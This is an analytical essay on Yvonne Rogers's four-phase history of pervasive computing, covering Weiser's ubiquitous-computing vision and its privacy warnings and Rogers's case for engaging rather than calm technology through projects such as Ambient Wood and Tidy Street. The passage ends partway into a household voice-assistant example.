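# Yvonne Rogers on the four phases of pervasive computing and its turn to societal challenges

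## The 2022 article and its four phases

Pervasive computing, also called ubiquitous computing or ubicomp, is computing built into everyday objects and places instead of confined to a desktop machine. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in California, set out its aims in a 1991 essay. In *The Four Phases of Pervasive Computing* (2022), Yvonne Rogers, a professor at University College London, divides the field's history into four phases, the first of which she calls "vision-inspired" and the last "societal-challenged".

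### The field and its terms

*The Changing Face of Human-Computer Interaction in the Age of Ubiquitous Computing* (Rogers, 2009) gives satellite navigation in cars as an example of how computers have become part of ordinary life: drivers who used to read maps now follow simple instructions and spend less mental effort on finding the way. Few of them would describe this as using a computer, although there is one in the dashboard. *Pervasive computing*, a topic page from the engineers' association IEEE, similarly contrasts computing that forms part of everyday life with computing as a separate activity at a workstation.

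*Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (2025) distinguishes laptops and phones, which people can use "anytime, anywhere", from pervasive computing, which operates "all the time, everywhere". A person goes to a laptop when there is something to do, whereas a pervasive system is already running wherever the person is, on hardware ranging from tiny sensors to distant data centres. These systems are usually set up in homes, cities, factories and hospitals.

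The same dashboard can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. Context awareness is a system's ability to sense where people are and what they are doing, and to adapt to it, as when the satnav detects a missed turning and works out another route. Calm computing is Weiser's ideal of technology that stays in the background and draws attention only when needed. A satnav that is silent for forty miles of motorway and gives an instruction just before the exit comes fairly close to this ideal.

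Ambient intelligence goes further by having the surroundings infer what people want and act on it for them. For example, a car could infer from the day and time that its driver is going to the office, and set the route without being asked. A data-driven system collects data about people and bases its behaviour on what it infers from that data. Many satnavs already do this by using the movements of other people's phones to estimate where the traffic jams are.

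In *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*, Rogers (2006) proposed an alternative to calm computing that she called engaging experiences, meaning technology that prompts people to think, explore and act. A satnav designed on that principle might help its driver learn the town's layout.

### Rogers and the "Grand Challenges" issue

Rogers trained as a psychologist and works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. The Royal Society's *Professor Yvonne Rogers FRS* singles out her learning technologies, her theories of how technology enhances what people do, and her part in developing in-the-wild studies, in which researchers put a prototype into an everyday setting and observe what people do with it. One of those theories, external cognition, is about how people use things outside their heads, such as diagrams, to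 help them think. She held chairs at Sussex, Indiana and the Open University before joining University College London, where she directs the Interaction Centre.

Her article came out in the July-September 2022 issue of IEEE Pervasive Computing. The magazine's published description presents it as a catalyst for realising ideas that Weiser described in 1988, three years before his famous essay. Sarah Clinch and Stephen Intille edited the issue's theme and wrote its two-page introduction, *Grand Challenges* (2022). In the abstract, they recall Weiser's vision from thirty years earlier and the obstacles he foresaw. They write that researchers have since built some of the specific things he mentioned, such as Lamming and Flynn's Forget-Me-Not, a portable memory aid, and that others have pursued his broader aim of computing that blends into the world.

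That abstract only looks back. The issue's contents, listed in order in the bibliographic database dblp under *IEEE Pervasive Computing, Volume 21* (2022), better show what the editors wanted from the field. Rogers's eight-page article comes first, directly after the introduction. Jakob Bardram then asks whether pervasive computing can move from sensing to acting and "change the world". Judy Kay writes on education, and Steve Hodges and Mike Fraser write on manufacturing by ordinary citizens. Angelika Strohmayer, Rosanna Bellini and Julia Slupska propose safety as a grand challenge and want it to replace security in the field's thinking.

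These titles suggest that the editors asked where the field should put its effort next, and that several of the answers concerned people's welfare more than hardware. Only Rogers's title suggests a history. She also wrote about the direction of computing outside this magazine. An online list of her publications, *Yvonne Rogers*, includes a commentary from the same year on human-centred AI, which she called "the new zeitgeist". This movement aims to design AI around people's abilities and society's needs as well as technical performance.

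### The phases

Searches did not find the article's text or an abstract, so the names and dates of the second and third phases are missing here, and the later sections draw on Rogers's other writings.

The first phase is vision-inspired, presumably by Weiser, since his ideas guided the whole issue. Rogers had described this kind of research in 2009, when she wrote that Weiser had been inspiring governments, researchers and developers for some fifteen years. The most prominent result was the Disappearing Computer initiative, through which the European Community funded many projects in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The projects were meant to find out how information technology could become part of everyday objects and settings, and whether it could then support people in ways that a desktop machine could not. MIT had a programme called Oxygen, Hewlett-Packard had CoolTown and IBM had BlueEyes.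 Telecom companies and universities tried to build complete smart homes, including Orange-at-Home and the Aware Home.

Rogers found that these efforts shared one aspiration, a room that would respond to a person's comfort, mood or need for information when they simply walked in, made a gesture or spoke. She saw an "enormous gap" between this dream of effortless living and what researchers had achieved by 2009, because building a room that reads its occupants correctly requires solving very hard problems in artificial intelligence. That gap is a plausible reason why research driven by the vision might have lost influence, but it does not establish when the first phase in Rogers's 2022 article ends.

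The last phase, societal-challenged, concerns the problems that computing causes in society. Rogers had already written in 2009 that the old horror stories about interfaces, such as the video recorder with its flashing clock, were giving way to more pressing matters, including the intrusion of pervasive technologies into people's bodies, minds and social lives. The magazine's next issue, at the end of 2022, was about pervasive surveillance and privacy.

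### What the division goes by

Both of the known phase names describe what motivates researchers. This is unusual, because histories of computing are mostly organized by type of machine. *La agenda de la computación ubicua*, a Spanish-language history of the field (Rossi, 2025), recounts that Weiser and his colleagues organized theirs this way, starting with the mainframe shared by many people, then the personal computer for each person, and finally an era of many machines per person. All four of Rogers's phases fall within that last era.

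*Proactive Computing* (2026) also has a sequence of four, but it is based on what systems can do, while Rogers's phases are based on what motivates the field. The sequence begins with reactive computing, which waits for a request, and moves through context-aware and predictive systems to proactive ones, which sense, predict and act before anybody has asked. Trust, privacy and accountability appear as difficulties that the newest systems bring, whereas in Rogers's scheme such difficulties are important enough to define a phase. When capability defines the periods, engineers deal with social problems as each new type of system arrives, and the field keeps moving in the same direction. Rogers's scheme allows a social problem to change what the field is trying to do.

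*Socio-inspired ICT* (2013), published nine years before Rogers's article, gives the history closest to the outline in her title. It describes a first generation of research that followed Weiser and aimed at hidden, networked computers. The second generation, around the turn of the century, worked on awareness, using sensors to let systems recognise a situation and interpret it. The next generation moves from single users and small groups to very large systems, with concerns on the scale of a whole society. Rogers was therefore not the first to describe a movement from Weiser's vision to society at large, though the 2013 paper attributes it mainly to the growing size of the systems.

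Rossi's history is a good reason not to assume that "awareness", as used in *Socio-inspired ICT*, is one of Rogers's unidentified phases. He divides Weiser's programme into two stages, with context awareness and mobile and distributed computers in the first, and calm and invisible computing in the second. The two accounts probably differ because Rossi looks at what the Xerox engineers were building in the early 1990s, while *Socio-inspired ICT* looks at when a whole research community turned to the subject. The engineers' work already included small devices that adapted to the time, the place and whoever was nearby. Either approach would be a reasonable basis for a phase, and the title of Rogers's article does not show whether she used one of them or something else.

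### Replacement or overlap

It is also unclear whether she thinks her phases replace one another or overlap. In 2009 she reported both kinds of account of human-computer interaction without choosing between them. One describes a series of three paradigms: human factors in the 1970s and 1980s, information processing in the 1980s and 1990s, and then a much broader approach that took in context, social situation and emotion. In the other, the second wave continues while the third begins. Her language about her own field leaned towards replacement, however. She called it "timely to move on" from calm computing, and she wanted researchers in human-computer interaction to decide what to throw out as well as what to take up.

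The later literature better fits the view that the phases overlap. *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* still begins its overview of the field with Weiser's line about technologies that weave themselves into everyday life. *From Sensor-Empowered Ubiquitous Computing to Embodied Intelligence* assesses the field against his original goals. It counts miniature computers, wireless networks, distributed sensors and context awareness as achieved, and smart homes, wearable computers and surroundings that adapt to people as partly achieved. Its unmet goals include autonomous physical action and lifelong learning, which sound more like the ambitions of present-day robotics than like anything Weiser wanted for an office. But researchers who still measure the field against Weiser's goals have hardly finished with its vision-inspired phase, whatever other responsibilities they now have.

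Rossi takes a historical approach and reaches a similar view. He argues that the stages of Weiser's programme cannot be told apart by date and that its more complex forms remain unfinished.

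## Weiser's vision of invisible computers, and what it said about privacy

Weiser's essay *The Computer for the 21st Century*, which likely inspired the first phase, appeared in *Scientific American* in September 1991. Weiser took writing as his model of a successful technology. Writing appears on street signs, billboards and sweet wrappers, and people absorb it at a glance without noticing that they are reading. Computers were not yet like this. The industry had sold more than 50 million personal computers, but using one still meant sitting in front of a box and learning jargon unrelated to the task.

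Weiser attributed this kind of disappearance to psychology. When people learn something well enough, they stop being aware of it, and only then can they use it without thinking and focus on a further goal. He found versions of this idea in the work of the philosophers Michael Polanyi and Martin Heidegger and the economist Herbert Simon. His other main example was the electric motor. A typical factory in 1900 had one engine, which drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Small, cheap electric motors then let manufacturers put one in every tool, and later several in one machine, until a typical car had 22. Drivers ignore these motors mostly because they are out of sight, rather than because they have learned to use them well.

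In the essay, Weiser uses "invisible" to describe both a familiar tool in plain view, which its user can inspect, and a hidden machine that she may not know about. He wanted both, and expected most of his computers to be "invisible in fact as well as in metaphor". The difference matters much more for a sensor than for a windscreen-wiper motor.

### The prototypes and Sal's day

The work at Xerox PARC began in late 1987 with a proposal for wall-sized computer displays. In *The origins of ubiquitous computing research at PARC in the late 1980s* (1999), Weiser, Gold and Brown also credit the laboratory's anthropologists. Led by Lucy Suchman, the anthropologists watched what people did with technology rather than relying on what they claimed to do. Their work shifted some of the engineers' attention from memory and processor speed to the social setting in which computers are used.

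The engineers built machines in three sizes. Tabs were about an inch across and worked like sticky notes. Pads were the size of a sheet of paper, and boards were electronic whiteboards, about 40 by 60 inches, on which people wrote with wireless "chalk". Weiser chose the sizes after looking around an ordinary room and counting perhaps a hundred inch-sized things with writing on them (labels, notes, clocks), ten or twenty sheets or books, and a board or two. He therefore wanted hundreds of computers per room. Pads were meant to be used like scrap paper, without individual owners, and he thought a pad that people had to carry from place to place was a failure.

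The machines also had to detect where they were. PARC adopted the active badge, a clip-on device from the Olivetti research laboratory in Cambridge that broadcast its wearer's identity to receivers around the building. Doors opened for people wearing the right badge, and telephone calls were forwarded to whichever room a person was in. The system also filled in people's diaries. If several people spent time in one room, it recorded a meeting and guessed the subject from the files on the room's display. Weiser insisted that none of this needed any advance in artificial intelligence. Later projects aimed to build rooms that would respond to a visitor's mood, which required much more than his prototypes did.

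To show what living with such machines might be like, he invented a day in the life of an office worker named Sal. Her alarm clock detects that she is stirring and offers her coffee; it recognises only "yes" and "no". Her windows show electronic trails of neighbours who have been out that morning. Circling a quotation in the newspaper with her pen sends the text to her office, and she finds a lost manual in the garage because a tab in its cover beeps. At work she shares a "virtual office" with a colleague, Joe, in which each can see the other's location and screens. Later, when she cannot remember a woman called Mary, she finds her by searching for recent meetings with more than six people she had not met with before.

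Much of this depends on records of where people have been. The story treats privacy as a matter of manners. Convention and limited data rates keep video of the neighbours off Sal's windows. Many people make their biographical details available only during a meeting, and Sal is glad that Mary left hers available afterwards. Nobody in the story wants Sal's records for a purpose she would dislike, and her employer, which presumably runs the system, never looks at them.

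### How one essay set an agenda

Few people used the machines. PARC had a working system for its own staff by 1994, and a Xerox subsidiary sold hundreds of boards before it closed in 1998. The tab and the pad never got past the prototype stage, according to *Technofutures in Stasis* (Hong, 2021), an article in the *International Journal of Communication* that draws on Weiser's papers at Stanford. The essay's influence must therefore have come from something other than the products' success.

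Hong recounts that in January 1991 the editor of *Scientific American* asked PARC for an article that would set an agenda, not a "catalogue of widgets". Weiser's early drafts covered data rates and the cell sizes of wireless networks in detail. After months of comments from colleagues, he cut most of this and was left with a story anyone could follow. Within days of publication Bill Gates was recommending the article to Microsoft's executives, and translations appeared in Japan and France.

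Weiser's vision raised technical problems that laboratories could start on straight away. He expected cheap processors and displays to arrive by themselves within the decade, but he was much less sure of software and networks. Operating systems were designed for computers whose parts stayed the same while they were running, whereas pads and tabs would come and go. Programs could not easily move from one screen to another. A mobile device would need three separate network connections, and nobody had invented one that could replace them all. In the 2012 essay *What next, Ubicomp?*, Abowd, a computer scientist who had spent nearly twenty years in the field, recalls that the vision excited early researchers because it was futuristic and yet seemed attainable.

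Hong's less flattering explanation is that the idea was vague enough to suit everybody. PARC held a workshop on ubiquitous computing in April 1993, and participants' diaries mostly record doubt and confusion about what it was. One participant saw this as an advantage and wanted it to be "all things to all people". The date of arrival was flexible too. Weiser's 1990 proposal to DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended its timetable in December 1993 with the words "This work ends, the future begins". His 1994 proposal put the same words next to December 1997. These explanations seem compatible, since a programme with solvable problems and no fixed end point can keep attracting money and students for a long time.

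### Privacy in the essay and after it

Weiser discusses privacy in three paragraphs, immediately after Sal's day. In the first, he calls privacy perhaps the key social issue. Hundreds of networked computers in every room, all able to sense the people near them, could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy", and one rogue tab might record everything that happened in a room. In the second, he says that active badges and automatic diaries, which already existed, could do real harm in the hands of corporate superiors, underlings, overzealous government officials or marketing firms.

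In the third paragraph, Weiser proposes cryptography as a remedy. Engineers already knew how to secure messages between machines and protect stored information, and building in these techniques from the start could keep private data from becoming public. He thought a well-made system might even protect privacy better than people were used to in 1991.

This list of threats has aged well, but encryption addresses only some of them. It stops an outsider from reading a message, but does much less against an employer who runs the badge receivers, because the employer is the intended recipient. The same problem appears a little later in the essay, where Weiser imagines asking for the designer of a suit you liked last week. The system can answer because it recorded where you and the suit were and that you looked at it for a long time. A clothing retailer would pay for that information, but Weiser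 presents it only as a convenience to the shopper.

Early designs at PARC kept everyone's location in one central store. By 1993 the group preferred to keep each person's location on that person's own computer, so that other programs had to request it. In *The Technologist's Responsibilities and Social Change*, Weiser (1995) answered two magazine columnists who had criticised the project, and proposed two principles for inventing socially dangerous technology. Engineers should build it as safely as they can, with every safeguard they can imagine, and tell the world that they are doing something dangerous.

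Weiser included the second principle because the first is not enough. He conceded that engineers can rarely build a safeguard that nobody can remove, so it depends on people's commitment to keeping it, with laws and social conventions where necessary. This differs considerably from the essay's confidence in cryptography. He also reported that the question had split his own laboratory, where some people stopped working on the technology altogether. He called their refusal honourable dissent, though he also compared refusing to work on such technology to an ostrich's approach.

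Olivetti's engineers also worried about the badge. Their system had a command that reported where a badge had been over the previous hour. A newsletter on their 1992 paper, *The Active Badge Location System* by Want, Hopper, Falcão and Gibbons, describes much of the text as an effort to acknowledge that people might find this creepy. But Weiser remarked in 1995 that Olivetti's laboratory was comfortable showing its employees' locations to anyone on the internet.

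Looking back in 1999, Weiser and colleagues gave probably the best diagnosis of the problem. They wrote that people usually discuss it as privacy when it is really about control. If a system is both extensive and invisible, its users can hardly tell where information is going, which device controls which, or what will happen when they walk into a room. On this view, invisibility, the quality Weiser had most wanted, is part of the problem. Weiser and colleagues also called the problem "unexpected", which is hard to reconcile with the warning about totalitarianism eight years earlier, though perhaps they meant that they had not expected the newspaper headlines.

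### Whether the problems came late

Hong thinks that even the 1991 warning was close to an afterthought. Weiser's papers include a draft of the essay on which a colleague had written that he needed "to at least acknowledge" privacy as a major concern. The published version "barely" did so, in Hong's word, and kept the subject apart from the main story of progress. Three paragraphs with a comparison to totalitarianism seem like more than a bare acknowledgment for a magazine essay. But privacy was not central to the vision either, since a colleague had to ask for the warning and it changed nothing in Sal's day.

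Hong argues more broadly that people who imagined this future overlooked unequal power and the money to be made from watching people. PARC's researchers tested inventions on themselves, so they designed for people like themselves, professionals in comfortable offices. One result was a coffee pot that alerted the whole laboratory when there was a fresh brew. In 1992 a local newspaper imagined another such worker, Kris, whose lift greets her by name and shows her a colleague's request for a report. Her office has new gadgets but the same meetings and chain of command, and she never asks who else can see her movements. Hong argues that when smart devices reached a mass market, manufacturers built them chiefly to serve advertisers and data brokers.

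The point about money is the stronger of the two. Weiser named marketing firms as possible abusers, but he seems not to have considered that they might pay for the system, in which case there would be no intruder for cryptography to keep out. He was less naive about power than the articles about him suggest. He put corporate superiors first on his list of possible abusers, and Hong notes that in a 1993 talk he rejected the idea of computers "magically meeting our desires". Dourish and Mainwaring (2012), in *Ubicomp's Colonial Impulse*, extend the complaint about power beyond the office. They connect the field's ambition to be everywhere with a colonial tradition of thought, and ask where innovation takes place.

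Weiser warned about surveillance in 1991, and by September 1992 the *New York Times* was calling a location badge an "Orwellian Dream Come True". It therefore seems wrong for the four-phase history to place such problems in its last phase, "societal-challenged".

A defender of the phases can answer that foreseeing a problem is different from organising a field around it. In 1992 the people wearing badges were mostly researchers in a few laboratories, who knew what the badges did and could argue with the colleagues who ran them. Twenty years later, as Abowd points out, people had bought billions of mobile phones. The problem now had victims, some companies had an interest in prolonging it, and researchers could study it in daily life instead of imagining it. The privacy literature gives this answer some support. Langheinrich (2009), in the textbook chapter *Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing*,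 still addressed the suggestion that privacy was a job for database specialists. This implies that not everyone yet regarded privacy as a central concern.

The answer works only if the last phase begins when the field turned to these problems, rather than when the problems first arose. It also doesn't explain why the turn took so long. Hong's evidence suggests that the wait for phones was only part of the reason, since journalists kept warning about privacy through the 1990s while funders and firms kept treating it as a side issue.

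### Two other ways to divide the history

Like the Xerox engineers, Abowd divides computing into generations by the number of machines per person, with ubiquitous computing as the third. In 2012 he thought it had succeeded so completely that it no longer made sense as a specialism. He suggested taking any paper from that year's Ubicomp conference and asking whether it could have appeared at another conference, then taking a paper from elsewhere and asking whether Ubicomp would have accepted it. He expected the answer to be yes so often that the boundary meant nothing. In his account, researchers promoted the idea to their various communities from 1991 to 1999, gathered around a few conferences and journals until about 2005, and have since been dispersing into the rest of computing.

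A count of machines is easy to check, but it doesn't show who owns them or who receives the data, so a badge at PARC and a phone full of advertising software belong to the same generation. Abowd's essay mentions privacy only in passing. His claim that the field has dissolved is also a problem for Rogers's account, because it would make her last phase a description of computing in general and leave pervasive computing researchers with no particular job. Langheinrich had in effect already answered this by arguing that sensible decisions about privacy require understanding the entire system, including what it collects and how, and that the people who build the sensors are well placed to explain it.

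*Socio-inspired ICT* divides the field into generations by what researchers were trying to achieve. The paper draws on a consultation of some 240 researchers that took about three years. Trust was one of the most common concerns, and some contributors wanted people always to be able to inspect what a system knows about them. The field had clearly noticed its social problems by then, but the paper lists them as research challenges alongside self-repairing networks and devices that form "goal tribes". It treats society largely as a very big system from which engineers can borrow design principles. A division by research aims can easily miss what happens to a technology after it leaves the laboratory, including that the people who run a system may want different things from the people it observes.

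Rogers defines her last phase by the effects of computing on society, which brings that conflict into view. Her phases are weaker on the early years because she dates a problem from when it became widespread. The argument at PARC, over which some of Weiser's own colleagues stopped work, therefore falls in a period named after his vision.

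## Rogers's case for engaging people instead of calming them

Early critics of Weiser's vision mostly worried about who would see the data. In her 2006 paper, *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*, Rogers instead doubted that anyone could build the calm world he had described, or that people would be better off living in it.

### Three strands of research

Rogers sorted the work that followed Weiser into three overlapping strands. The first was context awareness. An early system called comMotion tracked people's location and told them aloud to buy groceries as they drove or cycled past a shop. The location sensors of the time were often imprecise. Rogers expected them to improve, but thought it would be much harder to know what to do with the data. A system that guides people through an activity needs a model of what they are trying to do, and the existing models assumed that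 people were rational and predictable. She concluded that such systems would probably succeed only in very constrained settings.

The second strand, ambient intelligence, depends even more on guessing what people want. IBM's BlueEyes project was meant to detect people's physical and emotional states and respond to them. Its website listed among its achievements a television that turned on when someone in the room made eye contact with it. Rogers pointed out that people who are reading sometimes look up and stare into space, and would not want the television to turn on.

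The third strand was monitoring, mostly of elderly, ill or disabled people. The needs were clearer here. Cook's Collage, for example, showed a strip of recent photographs of the cooking so that a person with a poor memory could check whether they had already added an ingredient. Rogers mainly worried that researchers could take monitoring too far. Overall, she thought attempts at calm computing had produced prototypes that could seem trivial or demeaning.

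### Why she doubted that machines could infer what people want

Her explanation was that people vary too much in what they do, and in why, when and how they do it. Ethnographers, who study people in their everyday surroundings, had observed people ranging from those with Alzheimer's disease to high-powered professionals, and found that the circumstances of daily life were subtler and more changeable than theories of context allowed. Rogers added that judging another person's mood and intentions is a highly developed skill, and that people still get it wrong. She expected machines to make more mistakes than people do, and users to be less forgiving of those mistakes.

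She also asked whether success would be desirable. She compared the life of Sal, the office worker in Weiser's essay, to that of Victorian aristocrats whose servants were supposed to be invisible. People who leave planning and remembering to their surroundings might get worse at both. Designers would have to decide which activities the technology should take over, and she saw no obvious basis for deciding.

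The first of these arguments was about the computers of 2006, and it gets weaker as machines get better at inference. Only the second is an objection to calm as a goal, and it becomes more pressing as machines improve, because people then have more reason to hand things over to them.

### Proactive people

Rogers wanted researchers to move from proactive computing to "proactive people", who would use technology to do more for themselves. Designers would make sets of tools for a particular activity in a particular place, instead of putting computers everywhere. Teachers, doctors and scientists should be able to assemble and adapt these tools without a large team of computer scientists. In her 2009 paper, Rogers traced the idea to Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse, who set out in the 1960s to use computers to augment human intellect.

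She proposed three areas of practice, starting with play and learning. In a game called Savannah, children carried handheld computers around a school playing field that the software treated as an African plain. They played lions and had to hunt to keep up their energy. Afterwards they studied their trails on a large whiteboard.

The second area was science, where sensors were starting to produce more data than researchers could easily interpret. Rogers wanted schools to prepare children for this kind of work. In one approach, computers in a classroom simulate a natural phenomenon over a long period, and the pupils collect and analyse readings from several devices.

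The third area was persuasion, by which she meant helping people change their own habits. WaterBot, a device fitted at the sink, chimed when somebody turned off the tap and showed household members how much water each used.

On the first area, Rogers asked herself why children should be given expensive sensors when they can be very imaginative with a cardboard box. She answered that the two provide different experiences, much as a book and a film do, and that digital tools can connect physical exploration with new kinds of information. This is a good answer only if the technology shows children something they would otherwise miss.

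### Ambient Wood

Her best evidence for engaging people came from Ambient Wood, a project set in a real wood. Rogers, Price and colleagues explained in *Learning through digitally-augmented physical experiences* (2002) that the project aimed to teach children about scientific enquiry by adding digital information to the woodland in surprising ways.

The team installed a wireless network among the trees and hid small transmitters with a range of about ten metres. When children walked past one, a handheld computer might show them a local plant or animal, with a spoken commentary. Hidden loudspeakers played birdsong and made-up sounds to represent silent processes such as photosynthesis. A periscope showed videos of seasonal changes. The children also had a probe that measured light and moisture, and the system stored each reading with its location.

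Eight pairs of children aged 11 and 12 took part in the first study, and twelve pairs in the second. Two pairs at a time explored different parts of the wood and told an adult by walkie-talkie what they found. They then met in a tent, where a screen showed a map of the wood with a dot for every reading they had taken.

The researchers recorded the readings and observed what the children did and discussed. Each pair took about 80 readings on average, half of light and half of moisture. Children predicted what the probe would show in another spot and went there to check, or searched for the most extreme value. One pair connected their dry readings with the woodlice they had seen in the same place and with the information on their handheld computer. The map let the children compare the two habitats and suggest why different organisms lived in each. Rogers, Price, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2004)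 concluded in *Designing New Forms of Digital Augmentation for Learning Outdoors* that this kind of exploration promoted interpretation and reflection at several levels of abstraction.

Eighty readings per pair is good evidence that the children were engaged, but the evidence that the technology taught them more is weaker. The adult on the walkie-talkie kept encouraging them to explain what they had found, and a good teacher with a cheap moisture meter might have achieved much of the same. The map is harder to replace because it showed a pattern across the whole wood that nobody could see from among the trees.

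The equipment was close to Weiser's, with computers hidden throughout the wood that responded to people's location, but the designers used it to make children curious rather than to save them effort. The equipment was also expensive. Rogers acknowledged in 2006 that many of these pioneering projects had needed a lot of technology and many researchers, and she hoped later ones would be as cheap and easy to build as Lego.

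### Tidy Street

The Tidy Street project, in the English town of Brighton, was much cheaper and belonged to Rogers's third area, persuasion. Jon Bird, then at the Open University, ran it in spring 2011 as part of Change, a research programme on using technology to alter behaviour. Rogers led the university's contribution to the programme.

Seventeen of the street's 52 households took part, according to The Independent's *A gentle nudge in the right direction*. They read their electricity meters every day and entered the figures on a website, which compared their use with the averages for Brighton and other parts of the country. A giant graph on the road showed the street's consumption against the Brighton average. Bird chose manual readings over automatic meters because he thought reading the meter themselves made people more aware of what they were using.

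In three weeks the households cut their electricity use by 15 per cent, typically by turning off lights and appliances. One resident said her use had fallen to between a third and a half of its earlier level. Everyone said they had explained the graph to somebody else. However, the participants were volunteers, and the lengthening days between March and April probably account for some of the fall.

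The later figures, which Bird gave to Grist for *Change hurts* (2011), are less encouraging. After the first three weeks, 80 per cent of the households agreed to carry on, but only half were still taking part at six weeks. At six months, three households were reading their meters daily, and two of those had kept their use down. The figures cannot show whether the other fourteen households' savings lasted, because a household that stopped reading its meter also stopped supplying data.

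An attempt to repeat the project on Bainbridge Island, near Seattle, failed. Bird blamed the quiet suburban streets, where too few people walked past to ask questions. A simpler method reduced electricity consumption on the island by about 3 per cent. Every two months, all households outside a control group received a bill that compared them with their neighbours.

Research on ordinary energy displays suggests that Tidy Street's decline was fairly typical. Burchell, Rettie and Roberts note in *Householder engagement with energy consumption feedback* that earlier research found displays can help reduce consumption, but that interest in them is often short-lived and sometimes confined to the men of the household. Foulds and colleagues (2017) studied an online monitoring tool through its users' discussions and ten interviews. They found that people often began monitoring after deciding to make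 a change, so some of Tidy Street's volunteers may have been ready to save electricity anyway.

Rogers had partly foreseen the difficulty in 2006, when she wrote that people trying to give up a habit often relapse, and asked for long-term studies. She also expected pervasive technology to be most effective in the long term, because a device could deliver "gentle" nagging at moments when someone's resolve was weak. Tidy Street did not really test this, because its graph was on the road all the time, not just at those moments. By her 2014 keynote, *Mindless or Mindful Technology?*, Rogers had turned against the idea. She complained of "virtual nagging" and asked whether people really needed smart shoes that tell them when they are being lazy.

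### Research in the wild

Designers who cannot predict what people will do with a system will also struggle to choose realistic tasks for a laboratory test. Rogers therefore called in 2006 for more studies of pervasive technology "in situ or the wild", to find out how people adapt it and make it part of what they already do. Ambient Wood had shown her what such studies could reveal. For example, the children used the moisture probe on parts of their own bodies, which few people planning a laboratory test of an ecology tool would have thought of, and later enjoyed looking for those readings on the map.

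Tidy Street came five years after this call and supports it in another way, because the conversations with passers-by that Bird thinks mattered could not have happened in a laboratory. The failure on Bainbridge Island drew attention to those conversations.

Researchers who run in-the-wild studies lose control over what they are testing. Tidy Street's residents got daily meter readings, a website, a graph on the road and press attention all at once, so nobody can tell which produced the savings. In 2009 Rogers recommended combining methods that researchers had considered incompatible, including experiments and ethnography. A second street with the website but no graph would have been a useful comparison.

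### What engagement costs

An obvious objection to Rogers is that people have limited attention. Reading a meter every day is a chore, and a home where every appliance prompted its owner to reflect would be exhausting. Some jobs are better automated, because people want the result and gain little from doing the work. The designer Amber Case defends calm technology on these grounds in O'Reilly's *We are not bad at technology*. Her first principle is that technology should require as little attention as possible, and she wants people to reach their goals with the least mental effort.

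The energy studies strongly support this reply. Lockton and colleagues (2014) point out that most visual displays have no effect unless householders look at them regularly and can act on what they see. The bills on Bainbridge Island saved only a fifth as much as Tidy Street did in its first three weeks, but they reached almost everyone and took only a moment to read.

Rogers accepted some automation. She wanted to keep Weiser's principle that computers should appear when needed and disappear when not. According to *Yvonne Rogers*, a report of a lecture she gave in January 2007, she also saw a use for automatic alerts in domestic emergencies, when people may panic.

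Her later designs needed very little attention. In another Change project, a sensor on a supermarket trolley identified each product, and a row of lights showed how far the product had travelled: four lights for British produce, eight for European and sixteen for anything from further away. She had argued in 2009 that shoppers ignore most of the available information and rely on a few cues, so a display should provide just enough information.

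The dispute between Case and Rogers is less about how much attention a technology takes than about who makes the decision. Case would have little reason to object to the trolley's row of lights, while Rogers would object if its software chose the food. Engagement is clearly worth the attention it demands in Ambient Wood, where the purpose was to think. Its value is less clear for saving electricity, because some people want to understand their consumption and others just want a smaller bill.

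Twenty years after Weiser's essay, Cáceres and Friday (2012) asked in *Ubicomp Systems at 20* why his vision remained unfulfilled, and took up Rogers's challenge. They quoted her call to augment the human intellect and agreed that critics were right to question the original visions, which had never been templates. They also saw a new class of educational and assistive systems that offered more than convenience.

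But Cáceres and Friday's own answer mostly concerned infrastructure. Nobody could yet write a pervasive computing application that ran everywhere, and it was unclear who would pay for these systems or manage them. Consumers had proved unwilling or unable to look after their personal computers, so Cáceres and Friday favoured having service providers manage the systems, which would also help technology to "fade into the background". This came close to contradicting Rogers, who had wanted people to control how their systems were set up, changed and removed.

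They recognised the problem with their proposal and illustrated it with a home thermostat connected to the electricity grid. They did not claim to know whether the resident, who wants to be warm, or the provider, who wants to conserve energy, should control it. The thermostat could save electricity without anyone reading a meter, but possibly against the resident's wishes.

### Monitoring and persuasion

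Rogers already had ethical concerns about this kind of technology in 2006. Her main example was a residential care home where researchers had put badges on patients and staff, switches on doors and weight sensors in beds. The bed sensors were meant to track weight gain and loss, but they could also reveal how well residents slept and whether someone else had got into the bed. She called the motives altruistic but possibly naive, and asked whether relatives should receive such information.

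In the same paper, though, she complained that privacy had come to overwhelm the field at the expense of other human concerns. She thought persuasive technology could largely avoid the issue if users controlled the device and owned the data. This seems too optimistic. One of her examples was a phone application that let groups of teenage girls compare their step counts, and she considered peer pressure one of its strengths. That comparison could hurt a girl even if the data never left her group of friends.

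By 2009 she was researching these problems. She and her colleagues invented a fictional dieting system called DietMon, in which cameras hidden in a man's glasses photograph his food and a chip in his wrist monitors his body. They made two videos of him in the same situations, one showing the system favorably and the other unfavorably, and discussed them with people from varied backgrounds. Viewers of both videos raised the expected worries about privacy and security. They also raised issues the researchers had not anticipated, such as the stress of deceiving others and the effect on a person's sense of identity.

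Rogers also considered a monitor that sends a diabetic child's blood sugar readings to the parents' phones. A conventional usability test would check whether the parents could understand the readings. She wanted designers to also ask whether the readings made the parents more anxious, whether the child felt spied on, and whether the child had any say in what the device sent. *Being Human*, an earlier report she co-authored, proposed a separate design stage for such questions, in which designers would examine the values at stake and the trade-offs between the people affected.

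## Data-driven systems: privacy, surveillance, trust and social impact

In 2006, Rogers objected to Weiser's vision of calm computing partly because machines inferred people's wants poorly. They now do this much better because researchers train them on data from very large numbers of people. *Proactive Computing* cites a model of human activity trained on 700,000 person-days of unlabelled data from wearable sensors. Data from an arm sensor, which once showed only movement, can now help a system recognise that the wearer is cooking.

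Rogers's name for her last phase, "societal-challenged", suits these data-driven systems because they affect people who neither bought them nor use them. At the time, she focused mostly on how they affect people's thinking. In the Strachey Lecture at Oxford in February 2022, a few months before her article appeared, Rogers (2022) warned that people might trust technology too much and lose the ability to think for themselves, but she did not discuss privacy.

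### A voice assistant in a kitchen

These problems are easier to compare in an invented household. Nadia and Tom have a voice assistant in their kitchen that controls the heating and the front door and can order shopping. Tom set it up and has the password. Nadia's mother stays at weekends, and a cleaner, Rosa, comes on Tuesdays.

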